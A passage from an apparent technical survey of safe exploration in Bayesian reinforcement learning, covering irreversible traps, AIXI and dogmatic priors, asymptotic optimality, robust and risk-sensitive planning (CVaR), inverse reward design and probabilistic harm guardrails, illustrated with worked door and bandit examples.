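An agent with the wrong prior values the better-paying arm at about 0.7 − 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 0.6 per pull, above the other arm's 0.3. Until the loss occurs, each pull makes the agent slightly more confident in its false belief that the world is safe. No later reward in the run can make up for the loss.

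### A pair of mirror-image environments

Since a wrong prior does so much harm, a learning rule that did well without a prior would be useful. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives two simple environments and shows that no rule can do well in both. In the first, the agent receives a reward of 1 per step as long as it takes action a, but taking action b even once moves it to a state that gives 0 forever. The second is the same with a and b exchanged.

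Suppose the agent's first action is a with probability q. Over T steps, its expected regret is at least roughly (1 − q)T in the first environment and qT in the mirror image. These add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more. In ordinary bandits, an agent can try both arms and then keep to the better one, so its average regret per step shrinks towards zero. Here the agent has no relevant data before its first action, and if that action is wrong, it is already trapped by the time it gets any.

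Hutter calls such a pair of environments "HeavenHell" in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), and makes the same argument in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). The argument also applies to a Bayesian agent. With an even prior, the agent is indifferent between the two actions and expects to lose half of the possible reward. If it gives the first environment a probability of 0.9, it takes action a and expects to lose a tenth. The improvement comes entirely from the prior, so the agent must have had some information before it acted.

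Most theorems about regret avoid the problem by assumption. Kosoy writes that researchers commonly either assume the environment has no traps or divide time into episodes. With episodes, either the environment resets after each one, as in Osband and colleagues' bound for posterior sampling, or the definition of regret takes the results of earlier episodes as given. Under that definition, an agent can enter a trap and still have low regret, because even the best policy would do just as badly from then on. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for low regret in this sense eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring at random.

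*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) sorts the assumptions behind positive results into three groups: that every error is recoverable, that the agent already knows enough to avoid disaster, and that the agent can get outside help.

The agent at the door has one piece of such knowledge, that staying outside is harmless. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies how much such a safe default can achieve. In each round, the agent sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a policy prepared in advance. Committing can earn at most 1, but its losses have no limit. The agent knows that committing earns a positive reward on one familiar input, and that this reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance from that input.

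A safe default does not keep regret low if every input is unfamiliar. Suppose there are T rounds and every input is at distance T from the familiar one. Committing might earn 1 every time, or it might earn 1 − LT, and abstaining gives no information about which is true. An agent that commits even once risks a loss of about LT, while one that never commits may forgo a total reward of T. Any agent's regret is therefore proportional to T in at least one of the two cases. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm commits only on inputs close enough to the familiar one, and its regret grows more slowly than T if the inputs come from a fixed distribution. It assumes that similar inputs have similar consequences and uses no prior over environments.

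### AIXI

A designer who doesn't know which environments to put in the prior could try to include every environment a computer program could simulate. AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000 and developed in a 2005 book, is the Bayes-optimal agent for such a prior. These environments need not be Markov, so the agent's state is its complete history.

The prior favours simple environments. As *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) explains, a program of length ℓ bits has a weight of 2^(−ℓ). Each extra bit halves the weight, so a program that is ten bits longer than another counts about a thousandth as much. Let w(ν) be the prior weight of environment ν. The predictions of AIXI are the weighted average

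ξ(observations and rewards | actions) = Σ_ν w(ν) × ν(observations and rewards | actions),

and it follows the policy with the highest expected discounted reward under ξ. This is the posterior predictive from the BAMDP, applied to a much longer list of candidates. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so researchers use it as a theoretical ideal.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI, like any Bayes-optimal policy, is optimal only on average under these weights, and that it stops exploring once it is certain enough about its environment.

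Hutter claimed in 2003 that AIXI would learn every problem "of relevance", meaning that the proportion of its choices that were suboptimal would tend to zero. Because of the HeavenHell pair, he judged each choice from the history the agent had actually reached, so a fatal first action counted as a single mistake. Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI fails to meet even this weaker standard in some computable environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) attributes the failure to the prior, because AIXI may never learn to act optimally if its prior is bad.

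The prior still depends on the choice of programming language, because the same program can be longer in one language than in another. For pure prediction this choice matters little, since changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors. No such bound is known for AIXI, whose actions determine what it gets to observe.

### A prior that threatens disaster

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how badly AIXI can act under a poor choice of language. They scale rewards so that values range from 0 to 1. For any computable policy π, however poor, they construct a prior under which AIXI follows π as long as π's expected value exceeds a small ε.

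The construction adds one environment to an ordinary universal prior. While the agent follows π, this environment gives the same probabilities as the original mixture ξ. After any other action, the reward is 0 forever. The added environment has weight 1/2 and the original mixture has weight ε/2, so after rescaling the added environment has probability 1/(1 + ε). Every computable environment still has some weight, so the result is also a universal prior.

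As long as the agent follows π, the two parts of the prior predict the same observations, so Bayes' rule never changes their probabilities. The agent values any departure from π at no more than ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε, and values following π at more than ε. It therefore keeps following π and never collects the evidence that would refute the predicted disaster. With ε = 0.1, it gives disaster a probability of 0.91 and values any departure at 0.09 or less, so it keeps following π even if it expects π to earn only a tenth of the maximum.

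Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior*. An agent at the door could have a similar belief if it thought inspecting was as dangerous as opening. If it gave probability above 1/2 to an environment where every action except waiting leads to the trap, those actions would be worth less than 20 × 1/2 = 10, and it would wait outside forever.

In another of their examples, the agent receives a reward of 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly. If π gets only every third digit right, AIXI with the matching prior does worse than random guessing, which gets half of them right. A dogmatic prior can also make AIXI keep pulling any given bandit arm that sometimes gives a reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds another bad prior, which stops a computable variant of AIXI from taking any action.

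Leike and Hutter call the programming languages behind dogmatic priors unnatural, but they found no criterion that would exclude them. One idea is to require that the chosen language and some standard language can each describe the other in a short program. A dogmatic language can describe the standard one with about −log₂ ε extra bits, which is about 10 bits for ε = 0.001. In the other direction, the extra bits are mainly those needed to specify π and ε, so the description is short if the policy is as simple as "do nothing". Even a strict limit on program length would only move the problem to the choice of the standard language.

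The theorem applies only if the possibility of a trap can deter the agent. An agent that cares only about the next reward, as it can in the prediction game, will not be deterred by the possible loss of later rewards. If the candidates are MDPs in which every state remains reachable, and the agent looks further and further ahead as time passes, the Bayes-optimal policy becomes optimal. Including environments with traps among the candidates makes a dogmatic prior possible, but excluding them would be dangerous if the real environment has traps.

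Leike and Hutter prove that bad priors exist, but they don't prove that any standard programming language produces one. Their result means that a prior that covers every computable environment doesn't guarantee good behaviour. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it may never learn what would have happened if it had acted differently, so it can't determine from experience whether its caution is justified.

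### Agents that must try everything

An obvious remedy is to make the agent explore more than a Bayes-optimal one would. Researchers have judged such agents by *asymptotic optimality*, a standard that Lattimore and Hutter proposed in 2011. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the gap

V(best policy from the current history) − V(agent's policy from the current history)

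tends to zero with probability 1. In the weak version, only the average of this gap over time has to tend to zero. Several agents meet one of these standards. Posterior sampling meets the weak one if the agent keeps each draw for longer and longer periods.

Both versions measure the gap from wherever the agent is. In the trap behind the door, every policy is worth 0, so the gap is 0 and the agent counts as optimal. Leike and Hutter already doubted this was a good standard, because an agent can satisfy the weak version by going into traps where the best action is easy to find.

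In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that an agent guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment must try everything, including actions that could destroy it.

Their proof considers any course of action that the agent has the opportunity to take again and again, such as jumping off a cliff. Suppose the agent jumps exactly n times. Another computable environment behaves just like the true one until jump n + 1, then gives the highest possible reward forever. The agent never makes that jump, so it sees the same things in both environments and acts the same way. In the second environment, it keeps missing a chance at the maximum reward, so its gap does not tend to zero. This contradicts the assumption that it becomes optimal in every computable environment. The agent must therefore jump infinitely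 often.

If each attempt has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent, the probability of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.01, this is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. So the agent is, with probability 1, eventually destroyed or loses access to whatever could destroy it. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome "incapacitated" because, they argue, an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its ability before it could no longer destroy itself.

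The proof assumes that the true environment does not offer rewards approaching the maximum forever. This matters little in practice, because all the asymptotically optimal agents known to Cohen and colleagues try everything even without that assumption. The proof also makes a stronger assumption, that the agent must succeed in *every* computable environment. In the door example there are only two possible environments, and one inspection tells them apart, so an agent could find the best policy without risk. The danger comes from having to allow for an environment in which the next jump, unlike all the previous ones, leads to paradise.

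The conclusion gives no time by which the agent must be destroyed, so an agent that explores rarely enough might survive for longer than anyone needs it to. "Incapacitated" also covers harmless cases, such as an agent that has securely fenced off the cliff.

Cohen and colleagues compared three asymptotically optimal agents, including posterior sampling, in a 10 × 10 grid. Each cell had a 20% chance of being a trap that gave a reward of −30 per step forever, and the nearest positive reward was at least five moves from the start. Over 20 runs, the three agents tended to explore until they fell into traps. A fourth agent, which let a mentor choose its exploratory actions, earned more than all three. The comparison did not include a Bayesian agent without added exploration, so it doesn't show how often such an agent would have avoided the traps.

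Such an agent may give up exploring for good, as Sam does with parties after a bad start. In another example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but the agent thinks there is an even chance that this time will never come. With a discount factor of 0.9, the uncertain action is worth trying at the start. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will never give 1 rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455 on the same scale, so the agent chooses 0.5 forever, even if the other action starts giving 1 at step 200.

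Leike and Hutter's agent explores too little because of its prior. Requiring an agent to be asymptotically optimal makes it explore too much. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) conclude from these two results that an agent in a fully general environment cannot guarantee safety on its own, so they use mentors to guide it.

Work on asymptotic optimality continues. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) presents an agent called AIQI and proves that the gap between its value and the maximum eventually stays within a chosen margin ε. The try-everything argument still works with such a margin if the true environment always keeps the agent's value more than ε below the maximum and the guarantee also covers environments that change after the next attempt.

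### Exploring only where return is likely

Designers can also let the agent explore but restrict where it may go. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) notes that most exploration methods assume an *ergodic* environment, in which the agent can reach any state from any other. Most physical systems break this assumption. For example, a helicopter that has crashed cannot fly back to where it started.

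Their rule is that the agent should probably be able to get home. Suppose someone may recall the agent at a random time. A policy is *δ-safe* if there is a return policy that would then bring the agent back to its home state with probability at least δ. This probability covers both chance within an environment and uncertainty about which environment is real:

average over the belief of P(agent returns home after the recall) ≥ δ.

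Suppose the agent can leave the good room behind the door but not the trap. If the probability of a trap is p = 0.15, opening the door without inspecting leaves only an 85% chance of being able to return. With a required chance of return of δ = 0.99, the agent must inspect first, although the Bayes-optimal agent would open the door at once. If the good room also had no way out, the rule would forbid entering it even after an inspection, because using the ability to return as a proxy for safety also excludes permanent changes for the better.

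Moldovan and Abbeel explain why simpler definitions of safety fail. A list of forbidden states or actions isn't enough, because the same action can be part of a safe policy and an unsafe one. Requiring that some way home exist in every candidate environment isn't enough either, because the agent may not know which way to go if home is to the left in one environment and to the right in another.

Checking safety in the average environment can also give the wrong answer. Suppose a gate on the way home either always opens or never does, with equal probability. In the average environment, each attempt has a 50% chance of opening it, so an agent that keeps trying is certain to get through eventually. But the real agent has a 50% chance of being shut out forever. As with Sam and Alex, the difference is between ignorance and chance.

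Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is *NP-hard*, so an efficient general method for it would also efficiently solve a large class of problems widely believed to have no efficient solution. The proof turns a logical formula into a map. The agent can return home in at least one candidate environment only if some assignment of true and false to the formula's variables satisfies it.

Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. They plan in the average environment but subtract a penalty for each uncertain transition. If a move either always succeeds or always fails, and the agent gives success a probability of q, the penalty is 2q(1 − q), or 0.18 at q = 0.9. They proved that the resulting estimate never exceeds the true probability of getting home. The program first finds the best return policy. Then, among the exploration policies that satisfy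 the condition, it chooses the one with the highest combined reward and exploration bonus. After each step, it updates its belief and plans again. The method works with most exploration bonuses, including Kolter and Ng's. However, it can reject safe policies, and in the experiments the penalty was about twice as large as necessary.

In the first experiment, an agent explored grids whose squares had random heights from 1 to 5. It could drop to any lower square but climb only one level at a time, so a deep hole was a trap. It could see the heights of neighbouring squares before moving. An agent with the safety condition explored more of the grid than one without it, because the agent without it soon got stuck.

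The second experiment simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The belief came from satellite measurements of the terrain. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater that it couldn't leave. The table shows how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain in 15,000 steps, measured by the fall in entropy, and how long it took to plan each step.

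| Required probability of return | Fall in entropy | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 |
| No requirement | 3,214 | 1.6 |

Without a safety requirement, the rover quickly got stuck in a crater. A required safety probability of 0.98 in the average environment did no better, so the warning about averages matters in practice. Even the strictest correct requirement more than doubled what the rover learned. However, this was a simulation of a single area. The rover also replanned from its current square after every step, so the required probability limits the risk in each plan, not over the whole journey.

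*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) presents SafeMDP, which gives similar guarantees with less computation for MDPs without randomness. It starts with a set of states known to be safe and gradually expands it.

Both methods depend on learning about a danger from a distance. Moldovan and Abbeel stress that the belief must connect different states, so that the agent can learn about a place before going there. An agent with a separate set of Dirichlet counts for each state and action would learn whether a slope is too steep only by going down it. The rover's cameras serve the same purpose as the inspection at the door. In Kosoy's mirror-image pair, nothing the agent can observe beforehand distinguishes the fatal action from the harmless one. With an even prior, either action leaves the agent only a 50% chance of being able to return, so any stricter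 requirement rules out both.

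## 1973 to 2026: planning against the worst candidate environments

Moldovan and Abbeel limited where an agent could explore but did not change its objective. Other researchers have changed the objective so that a dangerous candidate environment gets more weight than its probability would give it. In the most cautious version, the agent ignores probabilities and plans for the worst candidate.

Satia and Lave studied this version in 1973, in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*. If V(π, θ) is the value of policy π in environment θ, their *max-min* policy achieves

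max_π min_θ V(π, θ).

A *max-max* policy instead assumes the most favourable environment. For any prior, the Bayes-optimal value lies between the max-min and max-max values. It can't be below the max-min value, because the max-min policy achieves at least that value in every candidate environment, and it can't exceed the max-max value, because that is the highest value achievable in any candidate. For Sam, the bounds are 32.81, from always relaxing, and 39.47, from partying whenever healthy in the mild environment. The Bayes-optimal value under an even prior is 33.44. Satia and Lave used these bounds in an algorithm for the Bayesian problem.

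### Robust Markov decision processes

A *robust MDP* gives each state and action a set 𝒫(s, a) of possible transition probabilities instead of a single distribution. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, proved that the main results of dynamic programming carry over if the sets have a property called *rectangularity*. This means that the worst probabilities for one state and action can occur together with the worst for any other. The Bellman equation then becomes

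V(s) = maxₐ min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′) V(s′) ].

Iyengar's work appeared as a journal article in 2005, the same year as a similar formulation by Nilim and El Ghaoui.

Rectangularity makes the problem easier to solve but can make the planner account for dangers that don't exist. Suppose a delivery robot has to cross two bridges and knows that exactly one is under repair, which will delay it by 10 minutes. If the sets are defined separately for each bridge, they allow both to be under repair, and the robot plans for a 20-minute delay.

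In the door example, the worst-case rule produces an odd result even with two candidates. An agent that inspects the door and finds a trap loses one step's reward, so its return is 0.9 × 10 = 9.

| Choice | Return if good room | Return if trap | Worst return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open unseen | 20 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Inspect | 18 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| Stay outside | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

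Staying outside guarantees 10 and inspecting guarantees only 9, so the agent does not inspect, however unlikely the trap is. Inspecting is useful only if the room might be good, and the worst-case rule gives that possibility no weight.

Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describes this as a general weakness of robust planning, which can sacrifice performance in the vast majority of cases for the sake of a very unlikely one. Rigter considers minimizing the largest regret as one alternative. An agent following that rule would inspect the door, as the last column shows, because staying outside has a regret of 10 if the room is good.

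### Percentiles and expected costs

Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, used the belief to decide which candidates the agent may ignore. For a chosen ε, such as 0.05, their criterion looks for the policy with the highest y that satisfies

P(V(π, θ) ≥ y) ≥ 1 − ε.

The probability is taken over the belief about θ, so the policy earns an expected return of at least y in all but the worst 5% of environments. Their earlier paper, *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, presents the criterion as a compromise between optimism and pessimism.

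At the door, however, the agent switches abruptly from opening it to staying outside as the trap becomes more probable, and it never inspects first. If the trap has a probability of 0.04, the agent may ignore it, so it opens the door for a return of 20. At 0.06 it can't ignore the trap, so it stays outside. The agent's choice doesn't depend on how bad the ignored cases are, so at 0.04 it would open the door even if the trap also carried a penalty of 1,000.

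*Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) notes that finding the best policy under this criterion is NP-hard. Robust MDPs offer an approximation. If a set of environments has a probability of at least 1 − ε under the belief, then with at least that probability, a policy's value in the true environment is no lower than its worst value over the set.

A designer can also keep harm separate from reward. In 2012, Kim, Kim and Poupart, in *Cost-Sensitive Exploration in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, gave actions a cost C as well as a reward and limited the expected total cost:

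maximize E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ c.

Both expectations cover chance within an environment and uncertainty about which environment is real. Suppose entering the trap has a cost of 1, the limit c is 0.05 and the trap has a probability of 0.15. Opening the door without inspecting has an expected cost of 0.15, which is over the limit, while inspecting has a cost of 0. The best policy is to skip the inspection with probability 1/3. Its expected cost is exactly 0.05 and its value is 16.77, compared with 16.65 for always inspecting. The agent therefore accepts as much expected cost as the limit allows for a gain of only 0.12.

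Lee, Jang and colleagues computed policies of this kind in *Constrained Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Linear Programming* (2017). The unknowns in their linear program are the discounted frequencies of each action in each hyperstate. There are infinitely many hyperstates, so they used a finite sample of beliefs and replaced each updated belief with a nearby one from the sample. They proved a bound on the resulting error in value that is proportional to the largest distance between a belief and its replacement. The bound contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ)³, which is a million for γ = 0.99, so it is informative only if the sample is very dense or the horizon is short.

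Posterior sampling can work under the same kind of limit. *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (2023) presents an algorithm whose reward regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes and whose total violation of the cost limit stays below a constant. But every episode starts from the same state, so the agent can't stay trapped after an episode ends.

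### Conditional value at risk

Percentile criteria ignore the worst cases, and the worst-case rule ignores all the others. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) averages over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. For a return Z and a level α between 0 and 1, define

VaR_α(Z) = the smallest z for which P(Z ≤ z) ≥ α,

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) × the integral of VaR_u(Z) for u from 0 to α.

CVaR at level 0.2 is the average return in the worst 20% of cases. At α = 1 it is the expected return, and as α approaches 0 it becomes the worst possible return. The table gives the CVaR of each choice at the door when the trap has probability 0.15.

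| α | Open unseen | Inspect | Stay outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.00 | 16.65 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 14.00 | 15.30 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 5.00 | 11.25 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 9.00 | 10 |

The agent inspects for any α between about 0.17 and 0.83. It is too cautious to open the door without inspecting first, but it still gives some weight to the good room.

*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) applied CVaR to the total return in a BAMDP, which guards against both an unfavourable environment and bad luck within it. Earlier methods had mostly guarded against either an unfavourable environment or bad luck within a known one. The paper's example is an automated taxi that doesn't know how heavy the traffic is today and may also get stuck at red lights. A very long journey usually involves both heavy traffic and red lights, so the taxi has to consider both when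 it chooses a route.

The method relies on a second way of writing CVaR:

CVaR_α(Z) = min over ξ of E[ξZ], with 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1.

We can think of ξ as the move of an adversary who changes the probabilities of outcomes to minimize the average return. The adversary can multiply any probability by at most 1/α, and the new probabilities must add up to 1. At the door with α = 0.2, the adversary can raise the probability of a trap from 0.15 to 0.75. The value of inspecting is then 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 18 = 11.25, as in the table.

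In a BAMDP, the adversary can spend this budget on the prior, on the transition probabilities, or on both. Suppose Sam has an even prior and parties once. With α = 0.4, the adversary can multiply the probability of any history by at most 2.5. Doubling the prior probability of the harsh environment raises it from 0.5 to 1, and multiplying the probability of illness there by 1.25 raises it from 0.8 to 1. The two factors multiply to exactly 2.5, so the adversary can guarantee that Sam is in the harsh environment and falls ill.

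Rigter and his co-authors turned this into a game in which the agent and the adversary take turns. They added a number y, which starts at α, to the hyperstate to record the remaining budget. After each action, the adversary chooses a multiplier for each possible next state, none larger than 1/y, and y is then multiplied by the one chosen for the state that occurs.

Their algorithm, RA-BAMCP, searches the game with a version of BAMCP:

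1. At the agent's nodes, the search chooses actions as BAMCP does.
2. At the adversary's nodes, it favours low average returns instead of high ones, with the same allowance for rarely tried moves.
3. The adversary has infinitely many possible moves, so each node starts with a few and gains more as the number of visits grows. A statistical model of the results so far suggests which move to add.
4. The program draws the next state from the altered probabilities and updates the belief.

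The adversary's options depend on the posterior predictive probabilities, so RA-BAMCP has to compute the posterior at every node. It therefore can't use root sampling or handle complicated priors.

Rigter and colleagues tested it on two tasks. In a betting game, the agent starts with 10 units of money and can bet up to 10 in each of six rounds. It doesn't know the probability of winning, but its prior has a mean of 10/11. In a driving task, a car crosses a town whose four types of road have unknown travel times. The table shows average returns over the worst 3%, the worst 20% and all of the 2,000 episodes.

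| Task and planner | Worst 3% | Worst 20% | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting, RA-BAMCP with α = 0.03 | 9.98 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Betting, RA-BAMCP with α = 0.2 | 0.00 | 20.09 | 46.84 |
| Betting, BAMCP | 0.00 | 17.07 | 59.36 |
| Driving, RA-BAMCP with α = 0.03 | 23.51 | 25.41 | 29.56 |
| Driving, RA-BAMCP with α = 0.2 | 18.91 | 27.76 | 38.33 |
| Driving, BAMCP | 5.56 | 21.46 | 50.16 |

The most cautious agent hardly bets at all. With α = 0.2, the agent does better than BAMCP in the worst fifth of games but still loses everything in the worst 3%. The choice of α therefore determines which losses the agent tries to avoid, and CVaR with a moderate α gives little protection against much rarer losses.

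Another planner in the comparison optimized CVaR in the average environment. With α = 0.03, it lost everything in the worst 3% of betting games. Averaging treats uncertainty about the game's odds as independent randomness on each bet, just as it did with the gate that either always opens or never does. In the average environment, the agent loses six bets in a row with probability (1/11)⁶, about one in 1.8 million. Under the actual prior, the probability is 1.9%, because a run of losses is quite likely if the game is unfavourable.

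### A gap in the theory of the game

The game relies on a claim that Hau, Delage and colleagues disproved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023). They list the method of Rigter and colleagues among those affected.

In their counterexample, α is 0.5 and a process starts in one of two states with equal probability. In state 1, the agent chooses between a reward of 0 and a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. State 2 always pays 10. If the agent takes the gamble, the worst half of outcomes averages −14. If it declines, that average is 0, the best it can do, but the game gives a value of 4.

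The error arises because the agent can see the remaining budget y in the game, which reveals what the adversary has done. If the adversary has put all the weight on state 1, it has no budget left to change the gamble. The gamble is then worth 40 on average, so the agent accepts. If the adversary has saved some of its budget, the agent declines. In reality there is no adversary to observe, and the agent has to choose one action for state 1. The game therefore lets the agent respond to information that doesn't exist, and can overstate the true CVaR.

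Rigter and colleagues measured actual returns in their tests, so those results don't depend on the false claim. However, a perfect solution of the game is not guaranteed to maximize CVaR. Methods that add the total reward so far to the state, instead of a risk budget, don't have this problem. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, went further and found an MDP in which no single policy that acts on the state and remaining budget is optimal for every starting level of risk. They recommend training a separate policy for each risk level that matters.

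*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes a related approach, applying CVaR only to the belief. The cautious estimate of value approaches the ordinary one as data accumulate, so the agent becomes less cautious as it learns. This happens only if the agent gets relevant data. An agent that stays outside the door learns nothing about the room, so it never becomes less cautious.

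### Uncertainty about the reward

So far the agent has known the reward for each outcome, but a designer can also get the reward wrong. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Alice doesn't think of lava, so the reward function gives it an arbitrary score, and the robot may drive straight into any lava it meets.

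Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the reward function that Alice wrote as evidence about what Alice wants. They assume that a designer is likely to write a reward function if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by the designer's true preferences. Let w be a list of true weights, one for each feature of the terrain, and let φ̃ be the average amount of each feature that the robot encounters in training when it follows Alice's function. Then

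P(w | Alice's function) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards, and Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over all the reward functions she could have written. The training environment has no lava, so the weight on lava affects neither the exponential nor Z(w). The posterior over that weight therefore equals its prior, and the robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was before it saw Alice's function.

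This knowledge makes no difference to a robot that maximizes expected reward. Suppose the weight on lava is −10, 0 or +10 with equal probability. The average is 0, so the robot takes any shortcut across lava. It can't learn from the crossing, because it never observes Alice's true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot draw a sample of weights from the posterior and plan for the worst of them. A shortcut over two squares of lava then has a value of −20, so the robot goes around the lava.

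They compared two versions of this rule, in which the robot finds the worst weights either for the whole path or separately for each step. The per-step version is more pessimistic but worked better. A small sample may contain one list of weights that penalizes lava and another that penalizes mud, but none that penalizes both.

They tested the method on maps with about 5% lava, after training on maps with none. With the method, the robot entered lava in far fewer runs, even when it had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements for each square. The method also helped when two sensors that had always agreed in training began to disagree. The robot then went to a target that both recognized. The problem was much harder when Alice defined the reward using the output of a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for a target before the robot began to reason about rewards.

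Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the robot avoids everything unfamiliar, so it would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. They suggest that it ask the designer about new terrain. They also warn that the method can't be expected to work unless the prior covers a reasonable approximation to the true reward. If the robot saw only the colours of the squares, for example, there might be no list of weights that described what Alice wanted. The follow-up *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) also requires a prior over true rewards and a practical way to approximate the posterior.

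### Bounds on the probability of harm

Planning for the worst case becomes less extreme if the agent considers only candidates that the evidence still supports. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, used this idea to design a guardrail, a program that checks each action and blocks it if the probability of harm might be too high. They compare the candidates to a committee in which one unknown member is right but could be outvoted. The committee's highest estimate of the probability of harm is a safe upper limit, but it may come from a member whose theory fits the data badly.

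Their guardrail ranks the candidates by posterior probability. It keeps a candidate if its probability is at least α times the total for that candidate and all those ranked above it. (This α is separate from the level used in CVaR.) The guardrail then takes the highest probability of harm that any of the remaining candidates gives. Let P(θ*) be the prior probability of the true environment θ*. If α is below δ × P(θ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ

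P(harm | action, θ*) ≤ the highest P(harm | action, θ) among the remaining candidates,

at every step and for every action.

The proof relies on a limit to how far the data can mislead a Bayesian agent. Bad luck can lower the posterior probability of the true environment, but the probability that it ever falls below δ times its prior value is at most δ. Otherwise, it stays above α, and since the total that the guardrail compares it with is at most 1, the true environment stays in the set.

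In the door example, suppose the trap is real and had a prior probability of 0.15. For δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.0075. The guardrail then keeps the trap as a candidate and blocks the agent from opening the door without inspecting first. It allows the agent to inspect, which is harmless in both environments. The max-min agent refused to inspect because it would lose a step's reward, but the guardrail checks only for harm and leaves the choice among permitted actions to an agent that can weigh the value of information.

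When the truth has a small prior probability, the guarantee can require a guardrail so cautious that the agent earns little reward. Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrail on a bandit with ten arms that explodes if a reward exceeds a threshold. The rewards depend on a hidden list of ten binary digits, and all 1,024 possible lists have equal prior probability, so δ = 0.05 requires α to be below about 0.00005. When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked nearly every action, and both deaths and rewards were low. It blocked few actions when α was close to 1, and the agent often died. At intermediate values, it performed much like a simpler guardrail that used the posterior predictive probability of harm.

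Total risk can also grow large even when the risk of each action is limited. Even a guardrail based on the true environment allowed many deaths when its threshold was a 10% chance of harm per action. If every action carried that risk, the probability of an explosion within 25 steps would be 93%.

They also proved a bound for data drawn independently from a fixed distribution. With such data, the posterior concentrates on the truth, and the guardrail eventually needs to check only the candidate with the highest product of posterior probability and probability of harm. The theorem doesn't specify how much data this takes. An agent's own experience rarely consists of independent draws, because its choices affect what it sees next.

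The open problems that Bengio and colleagues list include how to compute the posterior for realistic candidates, how to limit excessive caution, and how to stop an agent from finding actions that are riskier than a learned estimate indicates.

### When the true environment is missing

These bounds assume realizability, meaning that the true environment θ* is among the candidates and has a prior probability above zero. This assumption is hard to satisfy because the real world is far more complicated than any model an agent can store.

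Without realizability, Bayes' rule still produces a posterior. Bengio and colleagues note that, for independent data, this posterior concentrates on the candidates closest to the truth in relative entropy (Kullback–Leibler divergence). Planning with the closest candidate may still lead to poor actions.

Suppose the true probability that a party leaves a healthy Sam healthy is 0.55, but Sam still considers only 0.8 and 0.2. Sam reads a diary of 100 parties, 55 of which went well. Good results outnumber bad ones by ten, so the odds on the mild environment rise to 4¹⁰, about a million to one, and Sam becomes almost certain that parties are safe 80% of the time. Partying whenever healthy has a true value of 31.25, less than the 32.81 from always relaxing. Further parties will tend to make Sam even more certain of the 80% figure. The diary's 55% was a clear sign that neither candidate was right,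 but the posterior doesn't reflect this because it compares the candidates only with each other.

A worst-case rule over the same two candidates would have protected Sam, because the harsh candidate happens to be worse than the real environment. It would not give that protection if the real environment were worse than both candidates.

### Infra-Bayesian agents

*Infra-Bayesianism* is an attempt to reason well without realizability. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe just part of the environment, for example by giving a range for a probability. The agent assigns ordinary probabilities where it has grounds for them and plans for the worst where it has none, which is called *Knightian* uncertainty.

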